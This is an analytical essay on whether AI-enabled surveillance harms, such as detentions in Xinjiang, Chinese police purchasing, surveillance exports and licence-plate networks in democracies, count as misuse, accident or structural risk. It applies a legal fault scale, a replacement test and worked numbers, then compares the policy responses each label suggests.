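In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke wrote that the causes of harm are often mixed. He considered calling a harm misuse if it was caused mostly by ill intent, an accident if mostly by incompetence, and structural if mostly by incentives, but rejected the idea because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

In Xinjiang, leaders in Beijing and Urumqi meant to lock people up. Quotas gave local officers a reason to detain more people than they otherwise would have, and some officers filed reports without proper checks. "Misuse" accurately describes what the leaders did, but it does not explain why an officer with no grudge against a neighbour would report him.

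The legal scale from the same discussion describes individuals' fault more precisely, using five grades. The table applies these grades to surveillance with invented examples.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants the harm | A party secretary orders the detention of people who have committed no crime |
| Oblique intent | The harm is a known side effect | A company wants only the sale but knows the police will use its cameras to find dissidents |
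| Recklessness | The person knows the harm might follow | A bank finances a camera network for a government that has jailed journalists |
| Negligence | The person should have known it might follow | An agency gives officers a face-matching app without testing how often it is wrong |
| Accident | Nobody could expect the person to know | A programmer improves face recognition for phones, and years later a secret police force adopts the method |

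This scale is useful because the words "misuse" and "structural" both tend to leave out the people in the middle rows, who do not want the harm but profit from it. David Krueger made a similar point when he wrote "A known side-effect is not an accident" in the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*.

But the scale covers one person at a time, so it cannot show whether someone else would have done the same. A salesman who knowingly equips a secret police force is at fault even if a rival would otherwise have made the sale. He may therefore deserve punishment, but punishing him might not protect anyone if a rival would take his place.

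Definitions of structural risk conflict on whether it includes intended harm. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) limits structural harm to cases in which the system works as intended and its operator does not seek to cause harm. *Risk Areas*, a web page that summarises a report on AI safety, describes structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault". Both definitions exclude a police force's use of cameras to break up a peaceful movement. The replacement test, which follows from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, does not depend on intentions. A harm can pass it even if everyone involved intended the result, as long as others were ready to take each person's place.

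A definition based on this test is more useful for surveillance. If structural risk excludes everything intentional, it excludes most political repression, whatever the evidence shows about prices, competitors or career incentives.

### Three questions about four cases

Three separate questions avoid the need to decide what "mostly" means. The table gives a short answer for each case.

| Case | Did someone intend the harm? | Would a replacement have done much the same? | Did AI change the incentives of people without that intent? |
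|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Yes, at the top | County chief: yes. National leader: probably not | Somewhat, mainly for suppliers |
| Police purchasing in China | Partly, since officials wanted fewer protests | Mayor: probably. Central leadership: not necessarily | Yes for software companies, unclear for officials |
| Exports | Some buyers did, most sellers probably did not | Seller: often, unless its loan was essential. Buyer: often not | Yes |
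| Democracies | Hungary: yes. United States: disputed. Britain: no sign of it | Hungary and United States: probably not. Britain: probably | Yes |

The leaked speeches leave little doubt that officials intended the detentions in Xinjiang. China's government says that it wanted to prevent terrorism, but the detentions were still deliberate, because officials knew they were holding people without trial and without evidence that those people had planned any violence.

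The party prosecuted Wang Yongzhi, the county leader who released more than 7,000 detainees, so replacing officials at his level would have changed little. Chen's influence is harder to judge. Mass detention began in his first year, but Beijing's policy hardened at about the same time. A quieter form of repression continued after Beijing replaced him in December 2021, but the campaign had already passed its peak. We can therefore infer little from his departure about what another party secretary would have done in 2016. A different national leader would probably have mattered most, since Xi ordered the extra money and space for detention.

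AI gave suppliers a reason to take part, because they could profit from building the system. It changed police incentives less, because the police were under pressure from quotas that officials could have set without software. The best explanations for the leaders' decision also start with their fear of militants and separatism, not with cheaper surveillance.

**Police purchasing in China.** The harm is that people with a grievance are afraid to protest, or that the police detain them if they try. City police bought more facial recognition after unrest, which suggests that many officials wanted this effect. Others may have bought it mainly to impress their superiors. On the legal scale, an official with that motive would have acted with oblique intent if he knew that the police would use the software against petitioners, and recklessly if he only thought it likely.

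Hundreds of prefectures reacted to unrest in a similar way on average, so a different mayor would probably have bought much the same equipment. This is an inference, because nobody has yet tracked individual cities through a change of leader.

Mayors were under pressure from a promotion rule that is older than facial recognition. This case is therefore an example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure's effect on AI, in which existing incentives determine how people use a technology. There is less evidence for the opposite effect, in which AI itself makes officials more repressive. The clearest change was among companies, whose police contracts also helped them develop software for commercial customers. That gives companies good reason to seek police work, even though the engineers who write their commercial software may have no interest in protests.

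**Exports.** A Ugandan official spoke openly about hacking opposition politicians. Officials in Kenya and Ecuador said they wanted less crime, and some of them probably meant it. Sellers mostly wanted revenue, but a company that knows how its customer treats critics can't claim the result was an accident.

If one seller had refused, rich buyers could have found another, though poor buyers that depended on a Chinese loan might not have. The buyer's leaders mattered more than the seller. Malawi turned down a package that four other African countries accepted. Elections also seem to get worse in less democratic countries that buy surveillance technology during unrest, whether the seller is Chinese or American.

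AI clearly changed companies' incentives, because a firm that has developed facial recognition for its home market can sell it abroad at little extra cost. Private suppliers can also help a government get away with more surveillance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites research which found that privatisation lends legitimacy to surveillance that people would consider outside the law if the state ran it.

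**Democracies.** In Hungary, a new government changed how the same police chief treated Pride, although a European court ruling also pushed him that way. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security approved its face-scanning app after removing limits that earlier officials had kept, so different officials would probably have acted differently. Whether the department intended harm depends on what counts as harm. Supporters see the app as a way to enforce immigration law, but that does not explain why agents reportedly used it on protesters and other citizens.

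Britain has come closer to passing the replacement test, because police use of live facial recognition kept growing after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024.

People without bad intentions can help to build a surveillance system, and the best evidence of this comes from American licence-plate cameras. Sania and colleagues studied Flock Safety, a company whose cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data they collect but receive no legal or ethical training. Informal sharing with the police gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict access. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many are so vague that an audit would reveal little.

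A homeowners' association that collects surveillance data to catch car thieves does not intend to help anyone track immigrants or protesters. Sania and colleagues argue that a system scattered across many such groups is also harder to dismantle, because no one is in charge of all of it. But structural risk explains only how the data came to exist. A federal agent who uses a local contact to get around a state law is deliberately misusing the data, because the agent knows what the law was meant to prevent.

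### Someone always makes the decision

Almost every structural harm involves people who made decisions, so identifying a culprit is not enough to show that a harm was misuse or to rule out a structural cause. For example, engineers at Uber switched off the emergency brake, and governments ordered their armies to mobilise in 1914, even though railway timetables put them under pressure to act quickly.

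This objection is correct, and it weakens the simplest version of the misuse reading. Chen's orders prove that he was responsible, but not, by themselves, that Xinjiang would have been spared under another official.

Critics of structural explanations worry, conversely, that talk of incentives lets decision makers avoid responsibility. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race in AI as a force of nature "rather than a choice made by leaders like himself". Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AI safety, raised the same worry in the discussion with Krueger, and pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger accepted that this was a good argument about rhetoric, but he worried that without the word "structural", people would think developers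 only needed to be more careful, and would miss the incentives that discourage care.

Xinjiang still differs from the standard examples of structural risk because detention was the purpose of the policy. Uber's engineers did not want anyone to die, and most governments in 1914 would have preferred to get their way without a world war. Without the pressure they were under, they would have had no reason to cause the harm. Cheaper cameras may have made detention in Xinjiang easier, but more expensive cameras would not have removed the leaders' reason for wanting it. In judging whether a harm is misuse, evidence that someone wanted it therefore counts for more than evidence that someone made a decision.

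### Does every misuse become structural?

The structural reading has a similar weakness, because almost any useful tool makes some harmful act easier. Selling kitchen knives makes stabbing someone slightly easier, but nobody calls stabbings a structural risk of selling knives. If every change in incentives counts as structural, then so does every misuse of AI, and the term no longer distinguishes structural risk from misuse. Kilian's claim that most AI risks have structural underpinnings comes close to making the term this broad.

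The size of the change provides a way out. Suppose that there are 100 governments. Ten of them would persecute their critics at any price, 30 would do so only if it became cheap, and 60 would never do it. Before AI, ten governments persecute their critics. Once AI makes it cheap, 40 do. The share of cases that depend on the lower price is:

(cases after − cases before) ÷ cases after = (40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

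Now suppose that only two governments were waiting for a lower price. The number of persecuting governments rises from 10 to 12, and the share is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. Prices fall by the same amount in both versions, but it is sensible to call the problem mainly structural only in the first.

In the first version, all 40 rulers also intend the harm. Changing their minds would prevent all 40 cases, while restoring the old price would prevent 30. These numbers add up to more than 40 because 30 of the cases need both a willing ruler and a low price. Calling those 30 cases both misuse and structural is therefore a precise claim.

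Data is scarce, but Xu's study of Chinese counties provides a rough estimate of how much repression surveillance adds. Street cameras almost doubled political detentions in the pilot counties, which implies that nearly half of those detentions would not have happened without the cameras. Every county had the same central leadership, with the same attitude to dissent, so the difference came from the cameras. But the gap between the pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017, and these were mostly ordinary cameras. No one has produced a similar estimate for facial recognition, or counted the governments that began to persecute people because software had made it feasible.

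### What the label changes

People who see these outcomes as misuse will want to stop or punish those responsible. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, and suggests that the worst uses of AI for surveillance should count as crimes against humanity. Such measures make most sense for Xinjiang, where there is evidence against named officials. But prosecuting those officials would be hard, because China does not belong to the International Criminal Court and can veto a referral by the UN Security Council. They are safe from prosecution as long as their government protects them.

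Someone who sees a structural problem will want rules that apply to everybody in the same position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a coordinated change in behaviour is often the most effective response and sometimes the only one. Coordination requires agreement on what the problem is and what the limits are, a technical way to detect violations, and enough political power to punish them. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rivals signed these agreements because each stood to gain.

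That reasoning does not easily apply to domestic surveillance. Every country suffers from a damaged ozone layer, but surveillance of dissidents benefits the ruler and harms the dissidents, who take no part in the negotiations. Autocrats are therefore very unlikely to agree to give up these tools. The governments of exporting countries are more likely to agree to a ban on selling them, because if the ban covered all their companies, none would lose sales to the others. It would have to include many countries, since most deals with less democratic buyers involve sellers from outside both China and the United States.

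Measures against one culprit can also change the incentives of others. Kilian argues that American restrictions on chips created a black market and pushed China to develop its own chip industry faster. If so, a penalty may work for a few years but make the next one less effective, which would be a reason to impose it early and on all suppliers at once. The Chinese police still relied on American processors in 2025, so Chinese chips are far from fully replacing them.

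Some remedies apply under either label, so the choice between them matters less for policy than the debate suggests. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes several measures for democracies that would bind well-meaning and malicious officials alike. He wants the law to stop US agencies from buying data that people have shared with private companies and analysing it in bulk, which they can currently do. He would also give anyone facing action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Such rules would have been useful against the merging of records for immigration enforcement.

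*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) argues that spreading responsibility across many people makes regulation harder to write and enforce, so policies aimed at individual agents need to be paired with structural ones. Mistaking misuse for structural risk, or the reverse, can lead to ineffective policies. For example, stricter rules on cameras would not have saved most of the people Xinjiang's police detained to fill a quota, and banning one exporter does little for the opposition in a country that can afford to buy from another.

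Amsterdam eventually scrapped SlimmeCheck, software it had developed to detect welfare fraud, after a series of audits. The auditors did not have to prove that anyone had meant to discriminate, but they did need access to the software and a city government willing to act on their results. Tests before the pilot had shown that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, it is the only one that officials formally dismantled.
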